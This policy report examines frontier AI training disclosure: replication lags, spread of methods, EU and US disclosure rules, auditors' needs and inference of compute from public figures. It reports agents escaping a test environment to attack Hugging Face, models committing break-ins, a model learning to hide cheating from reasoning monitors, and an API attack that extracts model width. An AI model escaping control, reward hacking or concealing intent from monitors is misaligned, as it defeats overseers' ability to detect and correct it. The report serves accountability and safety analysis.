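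Epoch AI gives two reasons why four months may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more to public ones, and leading companies don't always release their strongest models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists longer gaps in later figures, with six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese developers, who make most of the leading open models, have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap may have narrowed for practical work since Epoch AI's window closed in May. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue.

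Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5, and it scored 148 on the index against GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI estimates Kimi K2.5's compute at 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and GPT-5's, speculatively, at 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, about 11 times as much. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, as it did on average up to 2023, six months of ordinary progress would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 1.7, leaving a factor of six or seven to explain. Part of that could be error in the GPT-5 estimate or tuning to benchmarks, and part is probably knowledge that reached Moonshot without OpenAI publishing it.

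Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) discusses how AI developers could replicate their rivals' advances. Researchers gossip, change employers and reconstruct methods from public hints, and knowing that a rival has succeeded gives them a reason to try. After Google DeepMind revealed only the outline of AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting protein structures, a small academic team built a rival called RoseTTAFold within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and may have used half the compute. Several laboratories also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

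A developer can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model, a method usually called distillation. This requires access to the rival model but no knowledge of how it was made. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation can cut compute several-fold. It works less well for small models. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into versions of Alibaba's Qwen, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 62% on a test of graduate-level science and the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 34%, against 72% for R1 itself.

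Epoch AI thinks none of these routes fully makes up for having a tenth of the compute. Leading laboratories copy too, by reading the open literature and hiring from smaller companies. Followers also still run their own experiments to find out what works. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could learn enough from leaked or published recipes.

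A short lag between leaders and followers is weak evidence that secrecy fails. Epoch AI assumes that a new training run takes about three months. If the lag were four months, a developer that waited for a rival's release and then trained a model from scratch would have about a month to work out the method. It seems more likely that the followers were already working on similar methods, or improved an existing model through post-training. The lag also doesn't show how quickly they would have caught up if the leaders had published everything. They might have taken two months, or still needed four because they lacked chips. The lag does limit how much a leader could gain by withholding a single detail, since all the leaders' secrets and extra compute together have given them a lead of months on public benchmarks.

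Secrecy could slow replication more in future. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* notes that if leading companies keep more of their improvements to themselves, developers with little compute could catch up much more slowly, although they would still gain from whatever progress the field shares.

### Which published methods other developers adopt

Most published training methods never reach the tools that other developers use. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, matched the code of seven public software packages for reinforcement learning on language models to papers from January 2025 to June 2026. Of 1,598 papers that proposed a general method, 37 (2.3%) had their method in at least one package by October 2026. Those methods spread quickly, with a median of about 30 days from publication to the first package. GSPO, a method for keeping reinforcement learning stable, reached one package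 in three days and four more within a week.

Few methods were left out because package maintainers rejected them. Of the 1,561 methods that stayed out, maintainers declined or redirected proposals for only 12, and 96% came from papers that nobody had cited in the packages' public discussions. Among papers whose methods were added, 41% had tested them on models with at least 30 billion parameters, compared with 10% of the other papers, and 29% had changed only a weight or a limit in the existing training objective, compared with 9%. Releasing code made no visible difference, since 44% of both groups had done so.

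These are associations, and a package can include a method that few people use. Still, they suggest that a method is much more likely to spread when there is evidence that it works at scale. One line in a leading laboratory's technical report may therefore pose a larger attention hazard than most complete papers.

Architectures spread more widely. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined the reference code in Hugging Face's transformers library, which many developers use to run language models. Of 48 language-model architectures added in 2025, 39 took at least two of their three main blocks of code from another model, most often Meta's Llama, compared with 2 of 15 in 2023. Part of the rise comes from the library's switch, around 2024, to writing new models as edits of old ones. Shared code also does not prove that one team learned from another. Still, Qwen3 differs from Llama in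 this library by only two added lines and two changed ones, plus an optional feature that is off by default.

A replicator also needs to know which choices mattered. Türkoğlu used language models to code 40 technical reports, with a program checking every quotation, and counted 73 claims of a new architecture or training method. Only 19 came with a controlled comparison of the model with and without the new part, and 34 came with no comparison. A reader of a report without one learns what the developer did but must run experiments to find out whether it helped, and those experiments are a large part of the cost of replication. A report with controlled comparisons gives a competitor more information and also lets a critic check the claim.

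DeepSeek-V3 shows how much a strong developer can take from others. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 17 innovations behind the model's pre-training, five of which DeepSeek had developed. The share from outside may be higher than 12 in 17, because developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek still had to combine and test the methods.

Programming contests provide the closest thing to a controlled test of disclosure. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) studied 19 contests to write algorithms for hard optimisation problems. In the earlier contests everyone could see the leading entries throughout, while in later ones the organisers hid the entries for the first two days. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many new records as closed ones over the same interval. In closed data-science competitions, record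 holders kept breaking the record at a nearly steady rate, while everyone else's chances of doing so fell sharply.

Yin and Wang expect frontier AI to follow the same pattern but did not test that. The contests resemble post-training more than pre-training, because a contestant can try an improvement without first paying for a cluster.

### How the recipient's compute and skill change the hazard

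The GPT-3 estimates, with savings of 8% or two weeks, concern one detail at a time, for teams that could already read most of the literature. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND are considering more information when they warn that stolen or leaked insights "could compress years of AI progress for adversaries". If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, someone who obtained three years of methods at once could cut it more than twentyfold. But much of that knowledge is already public, so they would gain only from the unpublished part.

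How much either kind of disclosure helps depends on who receives it. A volunteer group such as EleutherAI may save months, because it lacks the code and experience, but it cannot afford a frontier run; its GPT-NeoX-20B had about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters. A company such as Moonshot has skilled researchers but is short of chips. If it has a tenth of the leader's compute, a recipe that doubles efficiency still leaves it five times behind, and it may have been close to finding the recipe anyway. A leading rival has the compute to use a new method fully, and would gain more than anyone from methods whose benefit grows with scale. But it also has the staff to discover the method soon, so publication would mainly reduce the developer's commercial lead.

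A tested configuration with working code could save a government or company both the search for a configuration and the failed runs if it has bought a large cluster but hired few people who have trained a large model. Among the GPT-3 replicators, Meta in 2022 comes closest to this case, but it already had strong engineers, and its estimated gain from the code was only two weeks. None of these studies measured a less experienced team with a cluster of that size, so the saving for such a team could be well above the GPT-3 estimates.

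## What regulators, auditors and forecasters need to know

A training detail has accountability value if it changes what someone outside the company can decide or check. This is separate from how much it would help a competitor. For example, the total compute of a run helps a competitor very little, but it can determine whether a law applies to the model. Regulators, auditors and forecasters make different decisions, so they need different details.

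### Four questions about each detail

A reviewer can test the accountability value of a detail by answering four questions:

- Who would use it?
- What decision does that person face?
- What is the least detailed version that would change the decision?
- How could someone check that the developer's answer is true?

If the reviewer cannot name a decision that the detail would inform, it may still interest scientists, but disclosing it needs a justification other than accountability.

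The EU's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training compute to identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and it gives their developers extra duties. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, has to decide whether those duties apply. For a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the office only needs to know that the total is above the threshold. For a model near the threshold, it needs a figure to two significant digits and an account of what the developer counted, since leaving out some of the post-training could move the total below the threshold. It could check the figure against the number of chips the developer used and the number of days they ran.

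Naming the user of a detail also helps to decide who should receive it. An auditor can read a description of a data filter under a confidentiality agreement, which is much less risky for the developer than publishing the filter. Forecasters mostly work from public information, so a figure that only a regulator sees doesn't help them.

### The EU's documentation form

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code that developers of general-purpose models can sign and use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency rules.

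Developers can record their training details in the code's *Model Documentation Form*. Each item has three possible recipients: the AI Office, the national authorities that supervise AI systems in each member state, and downstream firms, which build products on the model. The table covers the fields about training, and its word counts are the recommended lengths.

| Detail | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream firms |
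|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model that this one modifies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture (20 words) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Main design features of the model (100 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training stages and methods (400 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasons for the main training choices (200 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
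| Types of data and categories of source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected data (300 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Subjects, regions and languages in the data (200 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cleaning and processing of the data (300 words) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measures to find unsuitable sources (400 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
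| Measures to find bias (200 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training time | Days and chip-days | One of four ranges | No |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Training energy | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | No |

Downstream firms receive their part of the documentation without asking. The two kinds of regulator receive theirs only after the AI Office makes a request, which must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. The rules, which the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* reproduces, also require recipients to protect trade secrets. Developers must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, but they need only consider whether to publish any of it. The EU therefore has a right to request compute figures but doesn't receive them automatically,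 and forecasters may never see them.

The form already varies the level of detail by recipient, as the third question in the test would suggest. The difference matters for compute, because national authorities see only the order of magnitude. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, Llama 3.1-405B and Huawei's Pangu Ultra took about 2.1, 3.8 and 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. These are all the same order of magnitude, so a national authority could not tell which model was close to the threshold, but the AI Office, which enforces the threshold, could.

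The fields about the recipe are much looser. The form's sample answer for the description of training names a common optimiser, one pass over the pre-training data and ten passes over a set of human preferences. It leaves out the learning rate, batch size and data mixture, so a competitor would learn almost nothing from it, but an auditor would not learn much either. The form has no field for whether test questions leaked into the training data, or for what the graders saw during reinforcement learning. The field on unsuitable sources gives illegal content, sexual abuse material and personal data as examples. A developer that removed papers on dangerous viruses could mention it there, but the instructions do not clearly require it. Developers of systemic-risk models document their safety tests separately, under the safety and security chapter.

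### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish a report that includes the model's intended uses, a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not require them to publish the number of tokens or parameters, the data mixture, the training method or the compute figure that determines whether the law covers the model.

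New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. After amendments, it follows California's approach closely, with the same compute threshold and similar duties. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. The Act also does not require developers to disclose the training recipe.

Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is about two-thirds of the state threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. If the true figure is just over one and a half times the estimate, GPT-5 is above the threshold, so the public cannot tell from the estimate which side the model falls on. OpenAI could settle this by stating "above 10<sup>26</sup>" or "below 10<sup>26</sup>", and a rival would learn very little from either.

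### How the EU has used its powers since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler (2026), a lawyer who represents model developers. Two days later, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. The Commission has not named the companies.

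Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, one about safety and security and another for companies that had not published the summary of training data that the Act requires. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the safety questions covered how developers stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations.

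In July, agents running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic also disclosed break-ins by its own models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that officials had learned of some cases from the press. On 6 November the AI Office therefore asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

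None of the questions in these accounts is about total compute, parameter count or energy use, though the requests may contain more than officials have described in public. This pattern makes sense because compute helps a regulator decide which companies to supervise. After an incident, officials need to know what the company did, when it noticed the problem and what it changed.

The Commission can fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for ignoring a request for information or answering it misleadingly, according to Mondaq. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, and in serious cases it can restrict the model's availability in the EU. It is also building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' statements, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In an open letter that Uuk summarises,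 the AI policy organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results.

### Why auditors need more than the model's answers

An auditor with black-box access can only send questions to a model and read its answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is not enough. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so they may never see a failure that needs unusual wording. When they do see a failure, the answers reveal little about its cause, and the model's own explanation may be wrong.

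Casper and colleagues describe two further kinds of access. An auditor with white-box access can examine the model's parameters and internal calculations, and so can search systematically for inputs that cause failures or fine-tune a copy to find out whether training has suppressed a dangerous skill without removing it. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the model, including methods, data, code and internal test results. This information helps the auditor decide which tests to run. For example, an auditor who knows that a developer trained a model on simulated phone calls can look for problems that such training might cause.

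Casper and colleagues base their case for wider access on existing research on attacks, interpretation and auditing. They did not test it by giving two teams of auditors different levels of access and comparing what each team found. Wider access also gives more people a chance to leak a valuable training recipe. Casper and colleagues propose limiting that risk with restricted interfaces, secure sites where auditors work on the developer's premises, and legal duties of confidentiality.

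*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) likewise calls for outside experts to check developers' claims using deep, secure access to non-public information. It argues that public transparency is not enough, because some details are legitimately confidential and others need expert interpretation. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. An evaluator embedded in the company for months would be closer to the upper levels and could watch a training run as it happens, whereas an auditor who arrives after release depends on the records the developer chose to keep.

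Three details of the recipe are especially useful to auditors, and none of them is an aggregate.

| Detail | What the auditor has to decide | Least detailed useful answer | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions in the training data | Whether to trust a benchmark score | The share of questions found, and the score without them | Search the training data for a sample of the questions |
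| Hazardous data that the developer removed | Whether the model lacks the knowledge or only refuses to share it | The subjects removed, and an estimate of how much the filter missed | Run the filter on a sample, or fine-tune a copy of the model on the subject |
| Whether graders saw the model's reasoning | How far to rely on reasoning that looks innocent | Yes or no, with the share of training affected | Read the training code and logs |

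If a model's training data contained a test's questions, the model may have memorised the answers. OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for exam questions by matching short strings of characters. It then scored each exam with and without the questions it had found, and reported the lower score. Disclosing this helps readers judge the scores without helping anyone build a model. The evidence is incomplete, though, because a search for identical strings misses translated or reworded questions.

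Developers can make a model less dangerous by removing hazardous text from its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, covering 300 million tokens, and the filtering did not noticeably harm their unrelated abilities. They could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. An auditor with black-box access would struggle to distinguish a filtered model from one that knows the material and declines to discuss it. The difference matters if the developer plans to release the weights, because users can remove a refusal with fairly little further training.

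The hazard also depends on how much detail is published. An auditor could use the full list of documents that the filter removed, but publishing it would show anyone planning an attack which documents to read, which is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. The public needs only the subjects of those documents and the filter's estimated error rate.

The third detail is whether graders penalised a model for suspicious reasoning during training. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers and auditors read this text for signs that the model is cheating or planning something harmful. During reinforcement learning, a grader, which is often another program, scores each attempt. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. When the researchers also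 penalised it for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. The absence of suspicious reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour if graders penalised such reasoning during training. One experiment cannot show how common the effect is in commercial models, but developers could easily disclose whether they trained a model this way, and the answer would not help anyone build a better one.

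### How forecasters fill in missing figures

Forecasters study how quickly AI is improving and why, and compute is one of their main inputs. When the developer provides the figures, Epoch AI calculates a model's training compute from its parameters and data, or from its chips and training time. For Mistral Large, it estimated compute from the reported training cost and the price of renting chips.

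When a developer provides nothing usable, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. It collects the scores of models whose compute is known, leaving out those that used compute inefficiently, and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score on each curve and takes the median. When Epoch tested the method on known models with their compute hidden, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

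This accuracy is enough to tell a small model from a very large one, but not to determine which side of a legal threshold a nearby model is on. In a list compiled around mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and another 22 that it thought were below but could not rule out. It gave no compute figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3, because reasoning models use extra compute while answering and so do not fit the curves.

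The method also assumes that higher benchmark scores come from more compute, so forecasters cannot use its estimates to measure how much of an improvement in scores came from compute. If a developer finds a way to get better scores from the same compute, the method overestimates the compute used. Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute this way for that reason.

Missing compute figures matter more for forecasts about a few leading models than for forecasts of how many notable models will pass a compute threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects these counts, although only 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023 had known compute. Extrapolating from all notable models, rather than only those with known compute, raises the projected number released in 2030 from 140 to 155. By comparison, the projected number of models above 10<sup>26</sup>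 FLOP by 2030 ranges from 61 to 528, depending mainly on assumptions about investment.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about five months after GPT-4.5, and published no compute figure for either. Epoch AI had found that the compute of the largest training runs was growing about 4.6-fold a year, so a forecaster following that trend would have expected GPT-5 to use roughly twice as much compute as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI got better returns from additional post-training on a smaller model than it would have from a larger pre-training run.

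The published estimates are too loose to confirm this. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, almost the same as its speculative figure for GPT-5. The estimate that Mertens and colleagues used for GPT-4.5 is more than 60 times higher. Depending on the estimate, GPT-5 used either about as much compute as its predecessor or less than a sixtieth. The first would mean that OpenAI's methods improved substantially in five months, and the second that they improved far more or that the higher estimate is badly wrong. Publishing each model's compute to one significant figure would remove most of this uncertainty, which affects any forecast of how far progress depends on building larger clusters.

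The final training run may also be the wrong thing to count. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final training of released models took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Zhipu AI and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A developer could therefore triple its research effort while the compute used to train its released models stayed flat, and a forecaster who watched only final runs would miss the increase.

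The three shares are uncertain. Denain and Wu had to estimate the compute of several models, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, although they consider that figure too low. The shares also measure spending rather than operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final runs' share of the arithmetic is probably higher. The totals for MiniMax and Zhipu AI came from the companies' filings for their Hong Kong stock listings. Such filings are a promising source because companies risk legal penalties for misleading investors in them. Denain and Wu hope for similar figures if OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX go public. A yearly total for research compute, with the share spent on final runs, would help forecasters more than a precise count for one model.

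### Whether aggregate figures are enough

Some people who want to protect training recipes could accept a compromise in which developers publish only their aggregate figures. This would suit forecasters, who would have most of what they now estimate if the figures included research compute. Regulators would know which developers to supervise, though the EU's requests suggest that they soon need other information.

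Auditors would gain much less. Suppose two developers each train a model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the same number of tokens, parameter count and energy use. One had test questions in its training data and graded its model's reasoning, while the other checked for both problems and avoided them. Their aggregate figures would be identical, but an auditor should trust the first model's benchmark scores and reasoning far less.

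The three answers auditors need are also short, and they would reveal little about how to train a good model. A developer could give them without publishing its data mixture, learning rate or reinforcement learning method. But the list covers only problems that researchers already know about. Few people outside the laboratories would have thought to ask what graders saw before experiments showed that it mattered. An auditor who can read the whole recipe in confidence could notice the next such problem, which answers to a fixed list would not reveal.

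## What compute, token, parameter and cluster figures reveal, alone and combined

A developer that publishes some of its aggregate figures usually reveals others, because simple arithmetic connects them. For example, anyone who knows a model's compute and number of active parameters can estimate how many tokens it processed in training. A reviewer therefore has to rate the figures as a set, together with whatever outsiders can already infer from the model, its price or the developer's data centres.

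### Two formulas for compute

The token formula, which Mertens and colleagues used for their 809 models, counts the arithmetic that the model needs:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Predicting a token takes two, because the model multiplies each active parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. The formula ignores some of the work of relating each token to the others in a passage, but the error is small. For Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, while a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10<sup>25</sup>, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre.

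The chip formula counts the arithmetic that the hardware performs:

C = N × T × H × U

N is the number of chips and T is how long they ran, in seconds. H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, which the manufacturer publishes. U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips reached. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish, so Erben and colleagues put U between 20% and 60% for most language-model training.

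The European Commission (2025) offers both formulas to developers in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Developers may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30%.

Outsiders usually know H and can guess U, so four unknown totals remain: compute, chip-hours (N × T), active parameters and tokens. Any two of these are enough to estimate the other two, except compute and chip-hours. Those measure nearly the same thing, so an outsider who has both can calculate the utilisation, but not the size of the model or the amount of text.

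### A worked example

DeepSeek published all four totals. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it gives 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, 14.8 trillion training tokens, and 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. The token formula gives

6 × 37 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

An H800 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers, so the chips could have performed at most 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 2.788 million chip-hours. The implied utilisation is about 33%.

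That percentage depends on details that DeepSeek also disclosed. Pre-training took 2.664 million of the hours, and counting only those raises utilisation to 35%. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion from the token formula. Using the higher figure raises the compute to 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and the utilisation to 39%.

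Numerical precision has a larger effect. DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster than 16-bit ones. Denain and Wu use a peak of 1.513 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for 8-bit training on an H800, which lowers the pre-training utilisation from 35% to 23%. If 8-bit numbers doubled the speed, as DeepSeek says they do in theory, utilisation would be 17%. An outsider who assumes the wrong precision can therefore be wrong by a factor of two about a developer's efficiency, or about its compute if only the chip-hours are public.

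If DeepSeek had published its other hardware and size figures but not its token count, an outsider could still have estimated the count from the pre-training hours and active parameters. Assuming 16-bit numbers and a utilisation of 20% to 60%, they would have calculated between 8.5 and 26 trillion tokens. The true figure was 14.8 trillion, so withholding it would have hidden little.

### Estimating a model's size from its compute

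If a developer publishes only the compute, the token formula gives the product of parameters and tokens but not either one. An outsider needs a rule for how developers divide compute between them. The best known, from 2022, takes its name from DeepMind's Chinchilla model and recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20P gives C = 120P<sup>2</sup>, so

P = √(C / 120).

The estimates from DeepSeek-V3's compute are about 166 billion parameters, which is about 4.5 times too high, and 3.3 trillion tokens, which is about 4.5 times too low.

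The error depends only on how far the developer departed from the rule. If the developer used r tokens per active parameter, the parameter estimate is wrong by a factor of √(r / 20), and the token estimate is wrong by the same factor in the other direction. The table applies the rule to four models. The unnamed small model comes from a list in the European Commission's guidelines, and the Llama token count follows from the compute figure above.

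| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Parameters estimated from compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 51 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 560 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 166 billion |
| Unnamed small model | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 33 billion |

The estimate is reasonable for Llama but 55 times too high for the small model. Developers often train small models far longer than the rule recommends, because they pay for extra training once, while a larger model costs more every time it answers a question.

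Mixture-of-experts designs break the rule differently. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter but only 22 per parameter in total, close to the rule's 20. An outsider who also knew that 5.5% of the parameters are active for each token could apply the rule to the total and estimate 705 billion parameters and 14.1 trillion tokens. That harmless-looking percentage would have cut the error in both estimates from 4.5-fold to about 5%. The match may be a coincidence, and one model cannot show that the rule works for these designs in general.

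The rule doesn't cover the reinforcement learning stage, where part of the compute goes to generating the model's attempts. If half of a model's compute went to this stage, an outsider who attributed all the compute to pre-training would overestimate the parameters by a further factor of 1.4. Chip-hours also become harder to interpret because utilisation falls. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training, but 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in the body of their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix. DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours are unusually easy to interpret because post-training took only 5,000 of the 2.788 million.

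### What the public interface reveals

Outsiders can also learn about a model by using it. In its last step, a language model turns a list of h numbers, its internal summary of the text so far, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the same h patterns, even though the vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens and h is only a few thousand. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this fact in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* to measure h, the model's width. They collected the scores for more than h random prompts and counted the independent patterns among them. The count stopped rising when it reached h.

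Commercial APIs did not show the full list of scores. OpenAI's returned scores for only the few most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bonus to the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers added the bonus to a few tokens at a time, which moved them to the top, and then subtracted it to recover the original scores.

For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole final layer of two old OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. Measuring the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the GPT-3.5 widths and asked the researchers not to publish them. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested defences including removing the bonus setting, refusing requests that combine it with visible scores, and adding random noise to the scores.

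Knowing a model's width narrows the range of possible parameter counts. In the standard design that GPT-3 uses, the number of parameters is about 12 × layers × h<sup>2</sup>, where h is the width. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so the formula gives 174 billion, close to the published 175 billion. DeepSeek-V3 is about 7,000 wide. An outsider who knew only its width and guessed between 40 and 100 layers would estimate 24 to 59 billion parameters. That range includes the model's 37 billion active parameters but is far below its total of 671 billion. DeepSeek builds its layers differently, so the agreement with the active count is partly luck.

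A model's output speed is a weaker clue. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast DeepSeek-V3 could generate text if the network between its chips were the main limit. In each of its 61 layers, the model sends every token to nine experts, the subnetworks of a mixture-of-experts model, and collects the results. Over the network the researchers assumed, moving this data allows at most 67 tokens per second. An outsider could reverse the calculation and use a measured speed to limit the possible combinations of layers, width and experts. But the researchers put the theoretical limit for the same model at about 1,200 tokens per second on a much faster network, so an outsider who guesses the network wrongly could be off by a factor of 18. A provider can also choose to serve a model slowly, so at best the measured speed rules out models that are too large to run that fast.

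Price is even harder to interpret, because a low price can reflect either a model with few active parameters, which costs less to run, or a provider's attempt to win customers. DeepSeek charges much less for V4 than American providers charge for comparable models. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) could not tell from public information whether cheaper chips, control of more of the supply chain or subsidies explained the difference.

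### What chips, costs and data centres reveal

The chip formula needs the type of chip, which developers often leave out. Ríos and colleagues searched the documentation, papers and code of nearly 4,000 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found no sign of the training hardware for at least 40% of them. Epoch AI has this information for only 38% of the closed models in its database. Outsiders can sometimes identify the chips that run a finished model from traces in its answers, because different chips round numbers differently. But the developer may have trained the model on other chips. Press reports indicate that DeepSeek trained V4 on a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips and runs it on Huawei's.

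Outsiders can estimate chip-hours, and therefore compute, from cost. DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million is 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. If only the dollar figure had been public, an outsider could have used Denain and Wu's assumptions of a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and a utilisation of 15% to 35%. With the 16-bit peak speed, these give between 1.0 and 4.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a range that includes the true figure of 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Even vague remarks about cost allow an estimate. When Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, Epoch AI inferred that training used between 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

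Comparing a model's compute with another model's also reveals something about both. Inflection AI stated that training Inflection-2.5 took 40% of the compute used for GPT-4, whose compute OpenAI had not disclosed. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Inflection had already reported 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for an earlier and weaker model, so Epoch used that figure as a minimum for Inflection-2.5 instead.

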